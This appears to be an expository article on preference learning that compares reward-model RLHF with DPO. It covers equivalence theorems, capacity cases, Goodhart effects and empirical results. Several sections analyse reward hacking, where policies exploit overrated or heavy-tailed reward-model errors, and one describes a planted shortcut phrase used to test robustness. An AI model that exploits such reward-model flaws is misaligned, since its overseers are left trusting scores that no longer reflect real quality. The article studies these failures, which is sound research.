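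The second theorem adds back the reference policy, so that direct training becomes DPO. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the policy network can represent the policies that, out of all possible policies, best fit the rankings.

These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' proof that DPO needs much broader coverage than reinforcement learning does. Their theorem limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so it compares the two methods over different classes of reward. Part of the protection that reinforcement learning seems to offer therefore comes from limiting the scores.

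Swamy and colleagues proved equivalence to find out which assumption was failing, since developers of the most capable models still used two-stage training. They were not recommending that developers drop reward models. In their tests on Reddit summaries, both routes had the same starting network, rankings and optimiser, yet the policies did better after training on fresh completions that a reward model had ranked.

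Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that a reward model can be easier to learn from finite data than a policy, even when both methods have the same information, because judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the goal without going through a wall, and a modest number of ranked routes may be enough to teach it that. A policy has to learn the right direction in every cell, so training it directly requires rankings that settle each of those choices. Reinforcement learning can instead use the reward model to compute the directions without more rankings.

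A third theorem supports this. If the first stage considers only simple reward functions and the networks can represent the results, two-stage training ends at the same policy that direct training would reach if it considered only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct training would lose nothing under that restriction, but it is unclear how to impose it except by training a reward model first.

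The explanation depends on networks needing fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Matching policy and reward classes doesn't guarantee this, since the two contain equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues treat this idea as a hypothesis and rely on other research suggesting that large networks tend towards simple solutions.

### When a network cannot represent the answer

In practice the classes rarely match. The InstructGPT team, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when one or both classes are too small. They first set aside the problem of finite data by assuming unlimited comparisons. They also assumed exact optimisation and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. They measured each resulting policy by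 the penalised objective, using true value in place of predicted value.

The reward class is adequate if it contains the true reward, and the policy class is adequate if it contains the ideal policy for that reward. Each class can be adequate or not, which gives four cases.

| Reward class adequate? | Policy class adequate? | Result with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the ideal policy |
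| Yes | No | Two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the ideal policy; two-stage training sometimes falls short |
| No | No | The routes tie if the classes match; if one class contains the other, either route can win |

The proofs for the two middle rows use a problem with three possible completions. Suppose these are a short answer and a long answer, which people like equally (true value 1 each), and a medium-length answer, which they dislike (true value 0). The reference policy writes each a third of the time, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy writes the short and long answers almost half the time each, and scores 0.96 on the penalised objective.

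**Only the reward class is adequate.** A policy network might be able to favour short answers or long ones, but not both over medium-length ones, because the medium-length answer's log-probability is always the average of the other two. In DPO, comparisons between short and medium-length answers push the policy towards short ones, and comparisons between long and medium-length answers push it equally hard towards long ones. These effects cancel, so the policy stays where it began, writes the medium-length answer a third of the time, and scores 0.67.

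Two-stage training learns the correct reward and then searches for the best policy that the network can represent. That policy writes almost nothing but short answers, or almost nothing but long ones, and scores 0.89. It loses half of the variety, but avoiding the middling answer more than makes up for that. DPO can't learn this policy, because its loss measures how well the policy reproduces people's verdicts on pairs, and a one-sided policy reproduces half of them badly. Shi and colleagues also prove that collecting new comparisons of the policy's current completions doesn't always close the gap.

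An inadequate policy class also makes DPO sensitive to which pairs people compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse DPO's fit as a sum of errors over pairs, each weighted by the number of times the pair appears in the data. If the dataset compared short with middling answers more often than long with middling ones, the effects of the two comparisons would no longer cancel, and the policy would favour short answers even though people's preferences hadn't changed.

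**Only the policy class is adequate.** Here the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must give the middling answer the average of the other two answers' scores, so it cannot score both of them higher than the middling answer. The same cancellation occurs during reward-model training, and all three answers receive the same score. Changing the policy then earns no extra reward, so the KL penalty holds it at its starting point, and the result is 0.67.

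DPO doesn't have to express people's preferences through that reward model, because its implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, which can be high for short and long answers and low for medium-length ones. With unlimited comparisons, DPO reproduces people's verdicts exactly and reaches 0.96. More reinforcement learning wouldn't fix the two-stage route, because fitting the reward model lost the information that people dislike the medium-length answer. The advocates' argument that an extra step can lose information is strongest here, where the step loses all of it.

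When neither the reward class nor the policy class is adequate but the two match, the explicit and implicit rewards are the same function and the two routes produce the same policy. DPO with fresh comparisons can then beat both, because those comparisons concentrate the model's accuracy on the completions the policy currently writes. If one class contains the other, neither route is better in general, and DPO isn't guaranteed to win even when the policy class is richer. In all four cases, each route yields the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the comparison depends on the quality of that reward, explicit or implicit.

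Which of the middle rows is more realistic depends partly on the relative size of the networks. A reward model only judges finished text, while a policy has to choose each token based on what the reference policy might write next and how good the finished completions would be. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's task harder, so if the networks are the same size, the policy is more likely to be inadequate. The reverse could be true if the reward model is much smaller. Shi and colleagues also show that, with limited data, DPO can need many more comparisons because its task is harder, even when both classes are adequate.

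### A small test of the four cases

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. A second model of the same type, already trained to score harmlessness, provided the true reward. They used that scorer as the adequate reward class, and created an inadequate one by training only the last block of layers and the output layer of a reward model. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. They trained each policy on 10,000 prompts and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

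As predicted, two-stage training did better with the true reward and a restricted policy, and DPO did better with a restricted reward model and an unrestricted policy. With both restricted, two-stage training did worse than DPO, which the team attributes to the weak reward model. With neither restricted, two-stage training gained a clear advantage as the team scaled up the rewards. The theory predicts that the two methods tie at the exact optimum, but also that DPO's updates follow the true objective less closely when rewards are large.

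This result is weaker support for training directly on existing rankings than it first appears. The DPO runs used fresh completions from the current policy, and the true scorer supplied the exact preference probability for each pair, whereas the restricted reward model had learned from a fixed dataset. DPO may therefore have won in that case as much because of better labels on new completions as because of the policy's greater capacity. A developer with only the original rankings wouldn't have those labels.

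Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment from the original DPO paper as an example of DPO beating two-stage training with a weak reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. But it also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores, and a weak reward model can't explain that. With the correct reward and exact optimisation, two-stage training cannot do worse than DPO, so PPO must not have reached the optimum.

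## The case that predicted values fail under optimisation

The theorems that compare DPO with two-stage training assume exact optimisation, meaning that the policy maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty. Sceptics think the learned reward is least reliable at that maximum.

A developer fits the reward model to one distribution of completions, and on that distribution its scores may be only slightly wrong, and too low as often as too high. Training then searches for the completions with the highest scores. A completion can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both kinds because it uses only the score. In the worked example, completion D had the highest score, so it is the most likely of the four to be overrated.

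### Selecting on a noisy score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of the effect. Suppose the true value of the policy's completions follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The predicted value is then normal with a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest predicted value among 100 completions averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

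True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true value. The selected completion therefore has an expected true value of 1.77. The reward model overrates it by the same amount on average, although it doesn't overrate the average completion.

| Completions sampled | Expected predicted value of the pick | Expected true value of the pick | Expected true value with a perfect judge |
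|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The overrating grows as the search widens, but so does the true value of the chosen completion. Picking from 100 completions with this noisy score gives a better result than picking from 10 with a perfect judge. A developer who trusted the scores would expect a larger improvement than the search delivered, but the search would still have helped.

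Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the share of a high score that is true value when true value and error are normal but not independent. If a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the share is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a and b at 1 and c at 0, this gives the share of one half used above. The result is stated for the case where true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. If the errors vary more and are negatively correlated with true value, the share can be negative. With a still at 1, b at 4 and c at −1.5, it is −0.25, and completions with higher scores tend to be worse.

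But normal variables have a straight-line relationship, so the score would be off by the same proportion everywhere, and the reward model would do worse than chance on held-out rankings, which a developer would notice. A reward model that does well on average and badly on the highest-scoring outputs must have errors with some other distribution.

### Errors with heavy tails

One such shape is a heavy tail, where the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose that half of all completions are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0, and that the reward model adds an independent error to each value. A completion that scores 10 is then either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10, and the odds that it is good depend on how much rarer the larger error is.

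| Score | Chance of being good, normal errors | Chance of being good, Laplace errors | Chance of being good, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

(The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors a scale of 1, and the Student-t errors three degrees of freedom.)

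With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is overwhelming evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large it already is, so raising a score above 1 adds no further evidence. With the heavy-tailed Student-t errors, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9. Very high scores then come mostly from large errors, which are almost equally likely for good and bad completions, and the chance that the completion is good falls back towards one half.

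*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds generally when true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and ends up no better than a random pick if they are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar result for unbounded true value. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of completions scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law,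 where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm, and they too attribute the difference to the tail of the error.

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem concerns the KL penalty, which developers use to limit the effect of reward-model errors. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then however high the target score and however small the permitted KL divergence, some policy scores above the target on average while staying within that divergence.

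For instance, suppose that the chance of a score above t under the reference policy is 1/t³, so that one completion in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such completions 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 7.5, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.07. With a threshold of a million and a new frequency of five in a million, the average score would rise just as much, with a divergence of 0.00014. The whole gain in score comes from the rare completions. Nearly all of the policy's completions are the same as before, so its true value hardly changes unless the rare ones are extraordinarily good or bad.

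This theorem does not assume independence. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the example, a training run that sampled a million completions would probably include none of the one-in-a-billion texts it would have to reinforce.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of true value, however, and give an example in which a small departure from independence breaks the result. In the example, true value is standard normal. The reward model adds a normal error with a variance of 4 for completions with a true value between −1 and 1, and makes no error for the rest. These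 errors are still light-tailed, and they average zero at every level of true value.

A completion that scores 6 is almost certainly a middling one that has been overrated, because only about one completion in a billion truly deserves a 6. Kwa and colleagues say that expected true value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. Working through the calculation gives a limit of 1, because even completions with the largest errors need a little true value to reach the threshold, so the top scorers cluster near the upper end of the middling range. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops increasing expected true value.

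The outcome is worse if the reward model is noisiest on the worst completions. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on true value, best-of-n converges, as n grows, on the level of true value where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, best-of-n with a large n does worse than a random pick. They simulated six cases in which the error shrank as quality rose. In four of them, true value peaked and then fell as n increased, and the largest fall took it below random selection. In one of these four cases, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, which would look like good accuracy in a held-out test.

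When error depends on true value, a lighter-tailed error can also do more damage than a heavier-tailed one. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is close to its minimum of zero. Expected true value then falls towards zero as the score threshold rises. It falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, because an extreme error then requires an even worse completion. At high thresholds, doubling the threshold divides expected true value by four if the tail's shape parameter is 3, but by eight if it is 4, which gives a lighter tail.

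These failures all depend on how predicted value relates to true value among the highest-scoring completions. Gui and colleagues plot average true value against a completion's rank by predicted value, and prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if this curve turns down somewhere. They also show that the top of the curve matters most when n is 64, because about half of the selected completions then come from the top 1% by predicted value. A fault confined to that 1% could determine the result of the search while barely affecting a reward model's overall accuracy.

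### Small average error, large regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a small average error on the reference policy's completions doesn't guarantee a good result from optimisation. They measure the result by regret, the shortfall in true value compared with a better policy. Their theorem also uses a coverage coefficient C, here the better policy's coverage ratio averaged over its own completions, instead of the maximum ratio. For any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible, and for any method of choosing completions, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which

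regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

The method may draw any number of samples from the reference policy and use each completion's probability and predicted value, but it gets no new human judgements.

For example, suppose that one completion in 400 is excellent, with a true value of 1, and another one in 400 is worthless, with a true value of 0. The reward model can't distinguish the two kinds and scores both 0.5. It scores everything else correctly, at 0.4, so its mean squared error is only 0.00125. A policy that wrote only the excellent kind would have a C of 400, so the theorem puts the worst-case regret at 0.18 or more. The regret here is 0.5, because a method that follows the scores writes the excellent and worthless kinds equally often and averages 0.5 instead of 1, however much it samples.

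The theorem concerns the worst case, and the damage it describes occurs only when the better policy is far from the reference policy. This complements Song and colleagues' local-coverage guarantee, which also weakens as coverage gets worse. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can deteriorate once n passes a certain point, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable.

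A result in the other direction shows what a developer can count on. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that predicted and true value have a correlation of r on the reference policy's completions, and proves that

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · (gain in predicted value − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the trained policy's C minus one. Unlike KL divergence, it rises steeply if a policy makes a few rare completions much more common.

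The first example in this section shows how cautious the bound is. Picking the best of 100 has a χ² of about 49, the correlation is 0.71, and predicted value rises by 2.51 standard deviations. The theorem therefore rules out only a loss in true value of more than 3.5 standard deviations. With independent normal errors, true value rises by 1.77 standard deviations. For the same correlation and amount of search, the theorem leaves open both a large gain and a large loss. The outcome depends on how the errors are distributed, which depends on what the reward model has learned.

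### What reward models learn besides quality

A reward model learns whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones in its data, and some of that has little to do with quality. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active on any text. Removing features one at a time revealed several with a large effect on the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer raised its score, as did conceding that the user was right and the model wrong, while web addresses lowered it.

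The penalty for web addresses comes from an imbalance in the training data. A commenter on the post counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address and 199 in which only the preferred answer did. A Bradley-Terry model with no other information would subtract log(940/199), or about 1.55 points, for a web address. That rule is right for 83% of these pairs. It becomes a fault when the policy learns to give useful links, or learns that leaving out its sources raises its score.

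The same commenter suggested that the reward model might judge more sensibly on texts like its training data, which the test prompts didn't resemble. The post's author replied that the model was poor. Removing the features also accounted for only part of the differences in score, and many of the other features seemed to track real merits, such as staying on topic. The post shows that such shortcuts exist in one old model, but not how common they are in better ones.

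A reward model's score can also depend too little on the prompt. Training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, and the model can often do this using the answers alone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore split the predicted value into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the prompt and answer together. A fluent, polite account of how tides work might have a high prompt-free reward even as a reply to a question about tax. Their method extracts the two parts without extra models and uses the prompt-free part to decide which training examples to prioritise. They report that this improved the reward model's generalisation and the policies trained with that model.

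An experiment by Gui and colleagues suggests how large the prompt-free part can be. Reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, first with the problem visible and then with it hidden. A Skywork reward model ordered 81.2% of pairs correctly with the problem visible and 79.2% without it. A Tulu model ordered 74.1% and 69.8% correctly. This isn't necessarily a fault, because good mathematical working may be recognisable on its own. Shuffling the question lowered the models' accuracy to about 64% and 61%, so they did use it to some extent.

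Several methods try to separate quality from other features inside the network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an information bottleneck, which penalises the representation for carrying details that don't help predict preferences. In the resulting representation, answers that exploit the reward model lie unusually far from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning, so a developer can look for them among the outliers.

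*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method by dividing the representation into two parts. The first is meant to hold the causes of people's preferences, and the score depends on it alone. The second is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. A small extra network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and the representation is adjusted during training to make that network fail. Another component is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so that neither can go empty.

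To test the method, they planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data they put it in front of 30% of both, so it was no guide to quality. A standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, which was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data. Their own model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%. On maths answers, length also had almost no effect on its scores, whereas the other reward models gave long answers lower scores.

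It isn't obvious why the method resists the planted phrase so well. The phrase predicted preferences in the training data, and nothing in that data labels it as a shortcut. Removing predictive information from the second part should, if anything, push the phrase into the first. The bottleneck on the first part may explain most of the resistance.

Yang and colleagues also used PPO to train policies against each reward model. The table shows their average maths scores on two benchmarks whose problems resemble the training data and on five others. Before this training, the policy averaged 66.9% on the two similar benchmarks and 80.0% on the other five.

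| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy's correct answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% / 83.0% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| Information bottleneck | 66.1% / 82.5% | 48.0% / 49.9% |
| Goal-conditioned | 68.3% / 82.2% | 72.5% / 88.5% |
| Two-part causal | 70.1% / 85.6% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

The causal reward model did best on both measures, though the policy trained on it scored only 1.5 and 1.1 points higher than the one trained on the goal-conditioned model, which learns its representation by contrasting good and bad answers. The second row matters more to the sceptics' case because the information-bottleneck model ranked pairs nearly as well as the standard one, but the policy trained on it lost 19 points on familiar problems and 30 on new ones. That policy's predicted value also diverged sharply from its actual results. This was one implementation, run by the developers of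 a competing method, but it shows that two reward models with similar accuracy can have very different effects on a policy.

### How often these failures occur

Defenders of reward models reply that most of the theorems show only that a harmful combination of reward, errors and policy exists. Whether developers encounter one, they argue, is an empirical question.

Some of the evidence in favour of predicted values comes from Kwa and colleagues, who looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The Starling model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. A direct search did find some high-scoring strings, but they were too improbable for a policy to gain much by exploiting them. A policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time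 would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. A developer can also rule out heavy-tailed scores by capping them.

Kwa and colleagues note that other researchers had already measured overoptimisation in practice. They infer from their own result that if the tails are light, the errors probably depend on quality, a problem that capping the scores doesn't fix.

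Gui and colleagues examined whether choosing answers by reward-model score makes them worse, using public data with 32 answers to each prompt and an automatic check of which were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In three of these, picking the highest-scoring of two or more programs was harmful, and with 32 programs the share of correct picks had fallen by 8 to 17 percentage points.

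Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a statistic designed to examine only the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help. This suggests that a reward model that fails on the highest-scoring outputs usually shows weaknesses elsewhere too, though the simulated failure with 82.8% accuracy did not.

The spread of the top scores, by contrast, was a worse guide than guessing. This makes Kwa and colleagues' test less reassuring, because it also examined scores without checking them against true value. One of the three reward models that did harm from the start was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked well behaved.

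Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite set of answers is enough to certify a reward model for a wider search than the set allows. Their real-data result covers choices among at most 32 answers from fixed policies. Reinforcement learning goes further because each update changes which completions the policy writes. After thousands of updates, the policy may often produce texts that would hardly ever have appeared among 32 answers from the original policy.

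## Does a separate reward model beat direct training on the same data?

In most published comparisons, a policy trained against a reward model has done better than one trained directly on the same rankings. This suggests that reward models' predictions usually help more than their errors hurt. However, the two methods tend to differ in several other ways at once, including the training algorithm, the prompts and the time spent on tuning, so the reward model is not always the reason for the better result.

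### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that online methods, which train on the policy's own recent completions, did better than offline methods, which train on a fixed set of ranked pairs, and attributed the difference to the on-policy completions themselves. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO did better than DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found PPO ahead, but by at most 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general tasks, whereas better preference data improved some results by up to 8%.

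A comparison of DPO with PPO can't isolate the reward model's contribution, because PPO also has a different loss, a critic and continual sampling. The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm matters too. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the outputs of their method to those of both DPO and PPO, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PPO, like their method, trains against a reward model, so the lead over PPO presumably comes from something else, such as starting completions partway through texts that people had preferred.

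### The same loss for both routes

Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences in the experiments on Reddit summaries that accompany their equivalence theorems. They first fine-tuned two open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on about 117,000 human-written summaries. At each size, the policy and the reward model both started from the fine-tuned model, with only the last layer changed for the reward model. Both then learned from the same 92,900 human comparisons.

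For the direct route, the team applied the DPO loss to the human comparisons. The two-stage route used the same loss, optimiser and settings, but on different pairs:

1. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post in the preference data.
2. The reward model ranked the 25.
3. The top summary became the preferred one in a new pair, and the bottom summary became the rejected one.
4. The policy trained on the new pairs.

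This procedure is a simple form of online DPO. The team sampled the summaries once, before training, whereas many implementations keep sampling as the policy changes. Training used only the order of the two summaries in each pair, not their predicted scores. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model can pick useful pairs, but it provides little evidence about whether the gaps between its scores are the right size.

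GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of posts on which GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The figures come from the version of the paper that Swamy and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Training after the human-written summaries | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
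|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on human comparisons, two passes | 52.2 | Not reported |
| DPO on pairs chosen by the reward model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human comparisons, then on pairs chosen by the reward model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of training steps, training on pairs chosen by the reward model gave a win rate about 6 points higher than training on human comparisons at both sizes. A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 6-point gap at both sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

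The last row fits less well with the idea that direct training loses nothing. The smaller policy had already learned from the human comparisons through DPO. A reward model trained on those comparisons then ranked the policy's new summaries, and training on the resulting pairs raised the win rate by another 9.6 points. A second pass over the human comparisons raised it by only 2.5. For the larger policy, the extra gain was 4.5 points, and the result was no better than training on the reward model's pairs without first training on the human comparisons.

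In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the human data. They report a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points in favour of the reward model's pairs. At full size, the gap should match the one in the main comparison, which is about 6 points based on the exact win rates. It is unclear why the two differ, and 6 is the safer estimate. The lack of change in the gap still matters because the team expects the gap to disappear once the policy has enough comparisons to learn from directly. The experiment gives no sign that 92,900 comparisons are close to enough, even for summaries of at most 53 tokens.

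### How much of the gain comes from the reward model

The two routes in this experiment still differ in both the judge and the summaries being compared. Human contractors compared summaries from a variety of older policies, while the reward model ranked summaries from the policy in training. Each of the reward model's pairs also consists of the best and worst of 25 summaries, which usually differ more than two summaries picked for a contractor to compare.

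Swamy and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate these effects, although they designed it to test whether reward models do better because they make more use of varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with narrower ones, in which the starting policy wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o picked the better one. At 1.4 billion parameters, the win rates were as follows.

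| Training on the narrow data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on GPT-4o's choices | 56.8 |
| DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices | 58.8 |
| DPO on GPT-4o's choices, then on pairs chosen by the reward model | 65.2 |

Using the reward model on the DPO policy's outputs still added 8.4 points, so varied data can't be the whole reason for its advantage.

In the first two rows, the direct route also trained on the policy's own summaries. Its deficit shrank from 6.4 points to 2, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Much of the gap in the main experiment may therefore come from the source of the summaries, with the reward model doing little more than labelling them. However, GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, which weakens this evidence and probably helps explain why direct training did so much better here than on human comparisons.

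Even on that reading, the reward model is useful because it can rank the policy's new outputs. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons can't train on those outputs until they have been ranked. The policy's own implicit reward could also rank them, though less accurately, and a developer with more money could pay people to do it.

The advantage also depends on the task. When the team cut summaries to two words, with GPT-4o choosing the winners in the training pairs, DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with the reward model raised it only to 23.2%. When the team instead ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that neither the policy nor the reward model could see, DPO scored 0.354, a further round with the reward model gave 0.352, and a second pass of DPO gave 0.358. Swamy and colleagues had predicted both results because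 they hypothesised that reward models help when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A two-word summary is about as easy to write as to judge, and a model that could judge word overlap would have to know the hidden reference, so it could also write it.

### Prompts without rankings

Two-stage training also lets a policy train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. The experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether this helps.

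*Policy Optimization in RLHF*, a short paper presented at ICLR in 2024, tested the idea on synthetic contextual bandits. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, so the situation stands in for a prompt and the action for a completion. The paper compares three methods that start from the same preferences:

- DPO, which trains only on the compared answers.
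- Training against a reward model on answers that the policy generates itself.
- The same, with additional prompts that have no preference data.

DPO performed poorly, and the method with additional prompts performed best.

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation that redundant examples make the best policy easier to find, even when the existing data already determine which policy is best. They added prompts to their summarisation task by taking posts from the earlier fine-tuning dataset, then had the policy summarise them and the reward model rank the summaries. They say this nearly tripled the training set, though the dataset sizes they list suggest a factor nearer 2.3. The win rate barely rose, from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller policy and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one, which counts against the explanation.

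Both sets of experiments favour training on answers that the policy generates, and their results differ only on whether extra prompts help. Swamy and colleagues' policy already had 25 of its own summaries for every post in a large preference dataset. Summarising one Reddit post is much like summarising another, so a language model that has learned to summarise tens of thousands of them has little left to learn from more. The policy in a synthetic bandit, however, has no pretraining. If the preference data cover few situations, the policy may not have learned how to act in the rest, and a reward model that generalises correctly can provide the missing training signal.

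Policies can also be scored more precisely on a synthetic problem, because its designer knows the true reward. With 600 GPT-4o verdicts, a benefit of about a point would be too small to detect reliably. Unlabelled prompts probably help most when the ranked prompts cover the task sparsely. For general chat models the benefit may be modest, since Ivison and colleagues found that extra prompts mattered less than the other three factors they varied, which were preference data, algorithm and reward model.

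### A 2026 comparison with full reinforcement learning

One round of relabelling is far less training than the thousands of updates in a typical reinforcement-learning run. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, provide a comparison closer to current practice. They mainly aimed to improve how generative reward models supply rewards, and included direct methods as baselines. The reward models and the direct methods learned from the same dataset, HelpSteer3, which contains 40,500 human preferences.

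The policies were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, each first fine-tuned on 6,000 examples. The direct methods were DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. The team used GRPO for reinforcement learning, on a separate set of 7,500 prompts. They ran everything twice, once with policies that reason at length before answering and once with policies that answer immediately.

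The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model on 805 prompts, adjusted for answer length. Unlike an explicit reward model, a generative reward model writes out a comparison of two answers and picks the better one.

| Training | Llama, reasoning | Llama, no reasoning | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, no reasoning |
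|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 26.1 | 29.6 | 28.7 |
| SimPO | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, explicit reward model (3 billion) | 30.5 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 26.8 |
| GRPO, explicit reward model (8 billion) | 33.2 | 30.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GRPO, generative reward model (3 billion), rewards from rankings | 36.4 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 34.8 |

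The explicit reward models are the fairest comparison with DPO, because both used only data on which answer people preferred. On Llama they beat DPO by 0.7 to 4.0 points, but on Qwen the only one the team tested lost by nearly 2. SimPO beat the smaller explicit reward model in all four columns. Differences of a point or two are within sampling error on 805 prompts, so these results support reward models much less strongly than the summarisation results do. The team built its reward models on Llama, which may have made them worse at scoring Qwen's answers.

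Reinforcement learning has a more consistent advantage on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with checkable answers. Policies trained against an explicit reward model beat the corresponding DPO policies in every setting, by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. For Qwen with reasoning, DPO lowered the starting score of 45.6% to 42.4%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it slightly to 46.8%.

The generative reward model in the last row led DPO by 3.6 to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. The model compared the eight answers that the policy wrote to each prompt, and each answer got a reward proportional to the number of others it beat. The generative model also learned from people's written reasons for their preferences, which HelpSteer3 includes but DPO didn't use, so the two methods didn't train on quite the same data.

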